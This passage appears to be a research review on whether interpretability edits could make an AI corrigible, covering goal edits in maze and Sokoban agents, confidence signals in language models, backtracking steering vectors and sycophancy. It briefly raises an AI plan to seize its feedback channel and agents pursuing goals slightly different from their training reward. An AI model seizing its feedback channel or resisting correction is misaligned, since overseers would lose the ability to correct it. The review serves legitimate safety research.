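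To measure this control, the researchers took the direct path to each square and calculated the average probability (a geometric mean) that the agent would take each step along it. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares with the cheese removed, the average was 0.647 after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after edits to all eleven. These are averages per step, so the probability of following a whole path is lower. With an average of 0.647, the agent has a probability of 0.647^10, or about 1 per cent, of going straight to a target ten steps away. It may reach the target more often than that, because the measure counts any detour as a failure.

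Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target. Another intervention subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the vector didn't make it more likely.

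The maze agent therefore has something like a goal that researchers can rewrite, though it is spread over several places and competes with another goal. The experiments show where the agent goes, but they aren't evidence that it searches by comparing possible routes before it moves.

### Planners with the goal built in

The evidence of planning is much better in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. The agent's network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next move.

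The team trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their readings usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extends these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes drops one that turns out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait five moves before acting.

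To test whether the agent uses these plans, the team designed levels with a short route to the solution and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction to the square where the long route begins. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate over 200 levels of each kind, for the probe's vectors and for random vectors of similar size.

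| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, random vectors | Route for a box | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These are high success rates for changing a plan, but the researchers changed only the agent's route. In every success, the agent kept its goal and still put the boxes on the targets.

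*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how another agent of this type builds its plans. The researchers identified 59 of the 96 channels in the agent's internal state as holding the plan. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. When they erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the plan channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

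They then read the planning method from the weights. Some weights start short path segments at the boxes and targets, and others extend the segments square by square until they meet. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which is a form of backtracking. If two paths for the same box compete, the one with higher activations suppresses the other. They also found the main components of this method in four other networks they had trained separately.

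In the same study, the success of an edit depended on how the researchers had located the plan. Changing the channels for box movements made the agent take the intended action in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent using vectors from earlier probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 per cent with the channels and 20.7 per cent with the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

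The team also edited the planner's weights directly. They multiplied the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, and the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level. The edit worked because the researchers knew what those weights did. It let the planner build longer paths but, again, did not change its goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues present their agent as proof that mesa-optimisers exist, meaning trained networks that pursue a goal through internal reasoning. They add that the agent has learned to value something slightly different from its training reward. The reward includes a small penalty for every step, but the values in the plan channels do not depend on a path's length. The agent usually chooses shorter paths only because they connect first.

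That is a planner, but it is far from the general-purpose search that Wentworth and Ruthenis describe. The boxes and targets enter the plan through weights that respond to how they look on the screen, and the method for extending paths only works for moving things across a grid. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that the agent's thinking time on a level doesn't correlate with how much of the level A\* has to explore, so the agent apparently works differently from A\*.

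*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network of the chess program Leela, which wasn't built for interpretability research. The researchers used tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. They patched activations from one position into another and found that activations at the squares where pieces would land later in the solution had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its next move. Zeroing a single attention link that carries this information also had a large effect. They concluded that the network looks ahead in many tactical positions. However, they followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several, which they would call search.

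Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the same network seems to find and then lose. It concludes that the network's learned prior preferences about moves override look-ahead in these cases, rather than look-ahead itself breaking down.

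If learned habits can overrule a plan, researchers could give the planner a new goal, or make it cautious, without changing what the AI does. Ruthenis's wrapper has the same weakness, since it examines only the thinking that passes through the search.

### Looking for goals in a more open world

An agent that can only push boxes doesn't need a planner that accepts other goals. *Searching for Goals*, a project inspired by Wentworth's proposal, therefore used a more varied setting called Craftax. This is a simplified, two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft, where the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It had about 5 million parameters and was trained for a billion steps.

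The first attempt was to look for goals in the agent's activations. Probes on the activations predicted the agent's likely next goals accurately, but so did probes given only the state of the game. What a player should do next is often obvious from that state, so the high accuracy was not evidence that the agent represents a goal. Steering with the probes' vectors also failed to change what the agent pursued.

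The project's second attempt edited the agent's weights. The project trained copies of the agent further on single tasks, such as killing cows or building bridges over water, for 50 million steps each. It then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the further-trained copy on its task.

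According to the project, the transplants probably strengthened existing reflexes, such as a tendency to collect coal when coal is nearby, even though the result looks like a replaceable goal. The project found no sign of long-range reasoning that could be given a new target. Different goals seem to depend on different sets of weights, and there was no common set that could be redirected to any goal. Each new goal also needed its own round of training before there was anything to transplant, much as the commenter with the Stockfish example had predicted.

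Larger agents may have a general planner even though one search in a small agent failed to find one. Wentworth argues that such a planner becomes worthwhile when tasks are varied, and Craftax may not be varied enough. The project notes that agents built on language models may have learned goals covering almost anything people would want them to pursue, because they were trained on so much text.

### Language models, and what a replaceable goal would take

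There is also some evidence that language models plan. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes by choosing a word to end the line and writing towards it. Features for possible ending words were already active before the model began the second line of a couplet. The researchers could change the planned ending by suppressing the features for one of those words, which led the model to write a line that ended with another.

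However, a rhyme is a very small goal, and changing it doesn't affect why the model is writing a poem. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the explanations in the Anthropic study hold only for the prompt examined, while their own analysis of weights applies to every input. Finding the planned word in one couplet therefore doesn't identify the part of the model that plans.

A planner with a replaceable goal would have to work out the consequences of possible actions and take its goal from a part of the network that researchers can edit. None of these networks clearly does both. The maze agent's goal is partly replaceable, but nobody has shown that the agent plans. The Sokoban agents plan, and researchers can redirect their plans with a high success rate, but the goal is always the same. The chess network looks ahead, though its learned heuristics can override the result, and the Craftax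 agent seems to react without planning. The single general-purpose search that Ruthenis assumes remains a hypothesis, supported by a reasonable argument but no demonstrated example.

The successes in mazes and Sokoban also depended on the networks laying out their activations like the board, so researchers could see a patch of high values at the cheese's location or read a row of arrows as a route. This will be hard to repeat for something like a plan to cut a hospital's electricity bill, which has no spatial layout for the activations to match. Ruthenis's wrapper would also have to pass problems about the AI's own reasoning to the search, and nobody knows how a network would represent such a problem or where in the network someone would write it.

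## Where does a language model represent its uncertainty, and what happens when it is changed?

Ruthenis's edit also needs an internal state that represents "this reasoning may be unsound". Researchers have found several states in language models that they call uncertainty, but most of them don't represent doubt about reasoning.

Suppose a language model is working on the hospital's electricity bill and has just written that a ward with no bookings is unused. It may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities as its next word, but this needn't reflect any doubt about the plan. The model may also be unsure of a fact, such as how many wards the hospital has, or have grounds to doubt a step in its reasoning, such as the step from "no bookings" to "unused". If somebody asks how sure it is, it will state a confidence, such as 90 per cent.

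The proposal requires the model to doubt all of the reasoning behind a plan, even when every fact in the plan is right. The model's stated confidence would help only if it accurately reflected that doubt.

Most of the research uses two measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, so 0 is perfect. A model that gets 70 per cent of questions right and always reports 70 per cent confidence has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

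### The spread over the next word

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In 2024, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues identified neurons in the last feed-forward layer that regulate how spread out those probabilities are. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), these neurons change the scale of a normalisation step, which rescales the activations. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 87 per cent. Halving all the scores reduces that to 67 per cent but keeps the tokens in the same order. Neurons like these can therefore lower the probability of a model's first choice without changing which token it is. Stolfo's work did not determine what computes the signal these neurons act on.

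In Gemma 3 4B, the spread separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). But a model that always picks the most probable answer has more confidence in that answer than in any other, so without another signal it could never detect that it had chosen wrongly.

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this kind of confidence by switching off attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and medicine. They defined confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. They then sorted a sample of at most 40 answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether its probability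 reached 0.5.

Next, they put a gate on every head to let its output through or block it. For each group of answers, they trained the gates to reproduce the model's answers, once under pressure to close gates and once under pressure to keep them open. A head whose gate stays open both times supports that group of answers. They took the heads that support confident errors, added heads that don't support confident right answers, and switched off the highest-ranked ones, ten in Llama and eight in each of the other two models. The same heads stay off for every question.

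Calibration improved modestly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama's ECE was 0.049 with the method and 0.057 with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the scores by one fitted number. That difference is no larger than the variation reported for the method itself. The gap was wider on a set of medical exam questions, at 0.037 against 0.056. Accuracy stayed about the same.

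There is less evidence that the chosen heads cause overconfidence in particular. Switching off only the heads that support confident errors cut Llama's accuracy on MMLU to 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing among four options, and raised its ECE to 0.47. Apparently the model needs those heads to answer at all. Switching off a random set did about as much damage. Losing ten random heads out of Llama's 1,024 is unlikely to be that harmful, so the random set was probably matched in size to one of the larger sets. If so, the comparison doesn't show whether the ten chosen heads work better than ten random ones, and a claim of specificity requires that evidence.

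The method also helped less with confident errors, its main target, than with correct answers given with low confidence. When every answer in a group is correct, the calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and 100 per cent, so the edit's larger effect was to make the model more confident in answers it already had right.

Ren and colleagues point out that developers could make the intervention a permanent edit by deleting the chosen heads. However, they tested the intervention only on questions with a fixed list of answers, and a request for a plan to cut a hospital's electricity bill has no such list.

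### Doubt about a fact

Anthropic's March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a mechanism for this kind of doubt. By default, the model declines to answer factual questions. Features for familiar people and things suppress that default, so the model names Michael Jordan's sport but declines to name one for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

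These features respond to familiarity and also change what the model does, which is good evidence of a causal mechanism. But they only track whether the model has come across something before, so they would not hold back a dangerous plan made entirely from familiar parts.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked more generally whether confidence determines when a model declines to answer. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked them again with a fifth option, declining to answer. A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the other factors they tested, such as patterns in the wording of the questions. They left a fifth model, Llama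 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined only 4 per cent of the time.

For a causal test, they steered Gemma. They chose 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 where it only slightly did. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a confidence vector. Adding the vector made Gemma decline less often, and subtracting it made Gemma decline more often.

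This is the most direct evidence that changing a model's confidence changes whether it declines to answer. But the researchers chose the questions partly by how strongly Gemma leaned towards declining, so their vector may encode that leaning as well as doubt about the answer. In a follow-up analysis, they found that steering worked mainly by moving probability between declining and the other options, which is consistent with both interpretations.

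In a final experiment, they told the models to decline to answer whenever their confidence fell below a set threshold, and varied the threshold. The models used their confidence to follow the rule. This is encouraging for Ruthenis's wrapper, where a low estimate has to trigger a fixed response.

### The confidence a model states

In their study of verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma 3 27B is asked how sure it is, it mostly retrieves a number it has already computed rather than working one out on the spot. Their prompts put a line break after the model's answer, and the activations there already represented its confidence, before any request for a rating. Steering these activations raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating had its greatest effect later, at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token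 immediately after the line break had no effect.

To test whether the line break stored only the answer, the researchers copied its activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating on a high-confidence question, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two questions of similar confidence had less effect. The signal also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 per cent.

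Two other findings from this study would complicate an edit. Probes could read confidence at places where steering had no effect, so a researcher who relied on probes might edit the wrong place. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, disrupting the line break had no clear effect, because the rating could also draw on confidence carried by the reasoning tokens. An AI that reasons at length may therefore have no single place where an edit could install doubt.

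Stated confidence is fairly easy to change. In 2025, Ziwei Ji and colleagues described a single direction in the activations that represents the uncertainty models express in words, and intervened on it to reduce false claims. But Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the direction for stated confidence is almost at right angles to the one that tracks accuracy. Moving the activations along one direction barely changes their position along the other, so an edit could make a model sound less certain without changing its internal estimate of its accuracy.

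In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise its stated confidence. They studied Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 99. They took cases where a model was confidently wrong and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In many cases, the model was less confident in the correct answer than it had been in the wrong one. Using these cases, they traced the inflated ratings to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Of the top ten components, eight in Qwen and seven in Llama were the same across all three sets of questions.

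They then subtracted an overconfidence vector from the top ten components while the model produced its rating. On one set of questions, this reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. On MMLU, the best reductions were smaller, about 33 per cent for Qwen and 57 per cent for Llama. Subtracting too much of the vector made calibration worse again.

These are large effects, but a lower ECE doesn't mean that a model is better at detecting its errors. If a model is right 20 per cent of the time and rates its confidence at 80 per cent, lowering every rating by 60 points removes the whole calibration error. Zhao and colleagues found that the components respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is right, and suggest that these components may impose high confidence by default. Reducing that default is useful, but it gives the model no new information about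 which of its answers are wrong.

This seems to conflict with the finding that Gemma's stated confidence reflects a real evaluation of its answer, but a rating can include both an informative signal and a large, constant upward bias. The models also differ greatly in size, and the studies looked for different things. Zhao and colleagues say they have found only part of the system that estimates confidence.

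The signal at the line break also helps a model detect its mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, and it got 75.5 per cent right. They then showed the model its answers and asked whether each was correct. It confirmed 98 per cent of the right answers, but also 68 per cent of the wrong ones. It changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it recognised. Overall, a second attempt raised its accuracy to 79.2 per cent.

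Among the wrong answers, activations at the line break predicted which ones Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outward signs, such as its stated confidence. This result is about predicting Gemma's verdict, so it doesn't show that the activations identify errors Gemma missed. The activations were much worse at predicting which changed answers would be right (0.61), though the outward signs were no better than chance.

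The researchers also corrupted the information about the answer and then restored only the activations at the line break, which brought back some of the model's ability to detect errors. The signal there is closer to the required "doubt" feature than anything in the other studies, because it reflects real grounds for doubt and also makes the model reconsider. But Gemma still accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers, and the researchers chose trivia because it involves no chain of reasoning for the model to recheck.

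### Doubt about the model's own reasoning

Probes can estimate whether a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained one on a model that reasons before making a forecast. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right only 70 per cent of the time, and at 0.75 it was right 44 per cent of the time. The probe's estimates were better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The probe could also give an estimate partway through the reasoning, before the model had reached an answer. This would be useful for a wrapper that has to judge an unfinished plan.

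However, the probe and the stated probabilities were equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 0.76. So on familiar kinds of question, the probe's probabilities were better calibrated, but the probe didn't find extra knowledge about which forecasts were wrong.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) comes closer to measuring doubt about a process. Its probes detected when a computation was running on corrupted input, even when the model's stated confidence did not reflect the problem. Stated confidence worked more like a check on whether the final answer looked plausible. The paper also warns that successfully reading such a state does not guarantee being able to predict what the model will do. Correctness probes therefore pass the prediction test, the weakest test for locating a feature, but they do not show whether the model uses the information they read.

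Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether models notice errors in their reasoning and whether doubt changes what they do next. Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) solved maths problems step by step. After each step, the model rated its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was correct. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each faulty solution. On a standard set of faulty solutions, Claude correctly identified that step 85 per cent of the time.

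The models' confidence rarely fell much when they made an error. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the step was between 95.3 and 99.9 per cent. Their confidence in the solution so far fell by ten points or more at 8.7 per cent of errors in Llama, under 2 per cent in Qwen and Mistral, and none in Phi-4. Later steps are more likely to follow an error, so Theron compared only steps at the same position in a solution. In that comparison, the AUROCs for telling sound steps from faulty ones were between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.56.

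The models also failed to combine their uncertainty across steps. If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain has only about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10). But the models' confidence in the whole solution was almost the same as their confidence in the latest step. An AI that did this could assign a small chance of error to each step of a long plan and still have high confidence in the whole plan.

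In the second part of the experiment, Theron cut solutions off after the first wrong step, inserted confidence ratings he chose, and had the models continue. Compared with a rating of 95 per cent, a rating of 10 per cent raised the share of solutions that ended correctly by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. In another version, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its earlier steps whenever its confidence in the solution fell below 50 per cent. This resembles Ruthenis's wrapper, except that the model checks its own work instead of consulting a person. Theron also inserted the same ratings after sound steps. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer under this instruction.

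| Model | Wrong step, rated 95% | Wrong step, rated 10% | Sound step, rated 95% | Sound step, rated 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.0 | 38.0 | 89.8 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6 | 32.5 | 76.2 | 53.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9 | 9.4 | 69.3 | 58.3 |
| Phi-4 | 3.5 | 38.5 | 90.3 | 81.2 |

In Qwen, Llama and Phi-4, the low rating with this instruction worked nearly as well as writing "Wait, I think Step 4 contains an error" (with the relevant step number). But the models responded to the inserted doubt whether or not it was justified. With the low rating and the instruction, Llama rechecked its work in 92.3 per cent of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7 per cent after a sound one. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5 per cent.

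Theron works out how accurate an outside monitor would have to be for such doubt to do more good than harm. Let p be the share of flagged steps that really are wrong, G the gain from doubting a wrong step, and L the loss from doubting a sound one. The expected change in accuracy is

p·G − (1 − p)·L,

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L). For Llama, G is 15.9 points and L is 22.8, so at least 59 per cent of the flagged steps have to be wrong. The threshold is 28 per cent for Qwen and 81 per cent for Mistral. For Phi-4 it is about 21 per cent, but that figure is uncertain because only 25 problems met Theron's criteria and the loss on sound steps wasn't statistically significant.

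Ruthenis wants the AI to start with a low opinion of all its reasoning. If one step in ten is wrong and the model doubts steps at random, p is 0.1, which is below the threshold for all four models. Blanket doubt would therefore make these models worse at maths. Ruthenis might accept that, since his AI would ask people about a doubted step instead of reworking it alone, but most of its questions would be about correct steps.

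Theron's experiment is also limited by its models, which are small by current standards and were not trained specifically to reason at length. He inserted the doubt as text and took no measurements inside the networks, so he leaves open whether the models detected errors internally that did not show in their output.

### Doubt that leads to deference

Ruthenis wants the AI to doubt whether its reasoning leads to what people would approve of. Even a perfect detector of errors would not supply that doubt, because all these studies define good reasoning by whether it reaches the right answer. A plan to seize the feedback channel could be sound in that sense, because every step would work. A correctness signal would give such a plan high confidence, and a more capable AI's plan would get even higher confidence. Researchers also can't label examples of reasoning that leads to what people would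 approve of as easily as they can mark trivia answers or maths.

To make a model corrigible, editing would also have to change how it responds to doubt. The models in these experiments lowered a rating, declined a question or rechecked their work. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the signal they found may be what makes reasoning models backtrack, and other researchers have looked for features linked to backtracking. But a model that backtracks uses its own reasoning to correct that same reasoning, so an AI with questionable judgement could replace one bad plan with another that it finds more convincing. None of the experiments gave the model a person to consult, so they don't show whether more internal doubt would make it ask for help and accept the answer.

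The hardest requirement is that only human feedback should remove the doubt. Gemma's natural confidence signal varies with how the model rates each answer, so it would rise whenever the model rated its own reasoning highly. Steering with a fixed vector can keep confidence down regardless of that rating, but it would lower confidence just as much after a hundred people had approved the plan. To meet the requirement, researchers would have to make the signal depend only on human feedback. Interventions so far have changed the signal's strength but not which evidence raises it.

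## Can the habits that govern a model's reasoning be located?

Doubt helps Ruthenis's edit only if it changes what the model does next. In the hospital example, a model that has just assumed that a ward with no bookings is unused could check that step, try another approach, ask somebody, or carry on. If a person objects, it could accept the correction or stand by its plan. It also has to decide when to stop. A model's reasoning policy is the set of learned rules it uses to make these choices.

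Thinking models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so many of their choices, such as when to backtrack, are visible in the text, though the rules behind those choices are not. To edit the rules for backtracking, researchers would have to find both what enables the model to backtrack and what makes it do so at one moment and not another.

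### A direction for backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for the first of these. They studied three distilled models, which are smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to reason like R1. Such models write about twice as many sentences per answer as ordinary ones (27.6 against 14.4), and a larger share of those sentences express uncertainty or backtrack.

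The team computed a steering vector for backtracking in four steps:

1. They had the models work through 500 tasks and used GPT-4o to label each passage of reasoning, for example as deduction, uncertainty or backtracking.
2. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the backtracking passages, including the token just before each passage, where the model turns to a new approach.
3. They subtracted the average activations over the whole dataset. If a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) during backtracking and (1, 1) overall, the vector would be (2, 0). They then rescaled it to the typical size of the model's activations.
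4. They estimated how much adding each layer's vector would change the model's next-token predictions, and chose the layer with the largest effect. They ignored early layers where the vector mostly reflected particular tokens.

On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Vectors for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way. The team measured how often each behaviour occurred, but not whether it occurred in the right places. A fixed vector encourages backtracking after both sound and faulty steps, much as Theron's inserted doubt did. The labels also had no category for asking for help, accepting a correction or stopping.

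*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a vector does more than make the model write "wait". The experiment used one of the distilled models, based on Llama 3.1 8B. The vector was computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually around the start of the previous sentence. It made the model backtrack without directly raising the scores of "wait" or "but" as the next word.

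They also computed a vector from the base model's activations on the same text, using the version of Llama from before the reasoning training. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). Both made the distilled model backtrack, but neither did so in the base model. The base model apparently already represents something relevant to backtracking, which training later connected to the behavior.

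It is unclear what the direction represents. It was active through much of the model's reasoning, including some parts with no backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking. Their main measure was also rather crude, since it counted the words "wait" and "hmm". Random noise raised that count too, though by much less than the vector did.

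### Knowing how and knowing when

If base models already contain some of the mechanisms for reasoning, reasoning training may mostly teach them when to use those mechanisms. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to make base models perform like their thinking versions without changing any weights.

For each pair of base and thinking models, the experimenters trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's activations, averaged over each sentence. It sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards what the thinking model would write. The base model then solved problems while the thinking model ran alongside it. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens,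 the autoencoder categorized the thinking model's activations, and the experimenters added the vector for that category to the base model's activations.

The result depended on how the thinking model had been trained. In four pairs where it was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on its own attempts, the combination closed about 76 per cent of the gap in maths scores. In four distilled pairs, it closed only 11 per cent. For example, a base Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 61 per cent of one set of problems. Steering with its reinforcement-trained version raised that to 82 per cent, compared with the 96 per cent that version solved by itself. Steering with a distilled version raised it only to 66 per cent.

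In the reinforcement-trained pairs, the experimenters steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. The choice of vector affected the results. In the two pairs they ran controls on, the full method closed about 77 per cent of the gap, while choosing categories at random closed 20 to 28 per cent. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

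Reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to teach a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation seems to teach new ones. The low figure for distilled models could also mean that the researchers failed to find good vectors for them. But the figure fits what Ward and colleagues saw in Llama 3.1 8B, which had a direction related to backtracking but didn't backtrack when steered along it. In the later experiment, steering that base model closed almost none of the gap to its distilled version.

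If a model can already check its work, researchers might only have to change when it does so. But the experiment doesn't identify the weights that determine when the model checks its work, because it gets the timing by running the whole thinking model at every step. Venhoff and colleagues think that a rule coordinating several behaviours over a long chain of reasoning would be hard to break down into individual features. The categories also lean towards mathematics, where a model has little need for a rule about when to consult a person.

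### Features that may only detect a word

Other researchers have looked for individual features that carry these habits. In 2025, Galichin and colleagues introduced ReasonScore, which picks out sparse-autoencoder features linked to reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) credits it with finding features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection in models like R1. If that is right, researchers would have a list of features to try editing.

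The methods researchers use to choose such features can select ones that only detect particular words. ReasonScore starts from a list of words associated with reasoning and looks for features that respond to them. Other methods compare text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't, and keep the features whose activations differ most. A feature that detects only the word "wait" would score well under either approach.

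Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the autoencoder's design makes this mistake more likely. They treat the activations during reasoning as the sum of a cue, which is always the same, and a remainder that varies with the wording and the steps taken. In their simplified model, the autoencoder describes the activations h with a code z that minimises

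‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of W are the available directions, at right angles to each other, and ‖z‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the entries in z. The second term penalises every unit that the code uses. Its effect is to shrink each entry by λ/2 and set it to zero if it was smaller than that.

When λ = 1, the cutoff is 0.5. A cue of size 2 shrinks to 1.5. A remainder of the same size, spread evenly over 100 directions, contributes only 0.2 in each, so the code loses all of it, along with the reasoning it carried in the activations.

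Ma and colleagues then tested real features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. When they inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into non-reasoning text, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became active. For the rest, they had a language model write non-reasoning text that activated the features, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but did not activate them. No feature passed all the tests.

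Their standard is strict: a feature must respond to reasoning in any wording and never to the wording alone. The network may still represent reflection even if its features fail this test, since by their own argument the autoencoder may have discarded that representation. The results are a stronger warning about editing, because amplifying a supposed "reflection" feature that really detects "wait" might make the model write "wait" more often without reconsidering anything. In a small steering experiment, amplifying such features barely changed the models' test scores.

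### Accepting correction and being misled

Willingness to accept correction is the part of a reasoning policy that matters most to Ruthenis, and some of the best evidence about it comes from research on factual sycophancy. A model shows factual sycophancy when it abandons an answer it would otherwise give because a user mistakenly favours another. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that this is a failure of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answers in light of new information in a conversation. The usual explanation is instead that training has taught the model to seek approval.

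One study gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions that they could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed such claims from users, but did so far more often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work. When a user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, the models more often chose the source's answer. It made little difference whether the user would see the answer, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking the user's approval.

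Models that resisted users also tended to resist better evidence. In a test where half the claims were correct and would have fixed a mistake, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the claim came from a reliable source, they adopted it 27 and 98 per cent of the time. Instructions to be less sycophantic made models update less on both users' claims and better evidence.

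To find out whether the two behaviours share machinery, the team edited Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given in to a user who either suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. They then estimated what would happen to the model's response if they set a single weight w to zero. The loss ℓ is higher the less likely the model is to give that response, and the estimated change in it is

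Δ = −w · ∂ℓ/∂w.

A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −0.5 has a Δ of 0.01, so removing it should make giving in slightly less likely. Each weight's pruning score was its average Δ over the 512 cases. The team also gave each weight a preservation score, the average absolute value of Δ over 512 ordinary questions and instructions. In each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005 per cent of weights with the highest preservation scores. From the rest, they set the 1,000 weights with the highest pruning scores to zero, roughly one in ten million of the eligible weights.

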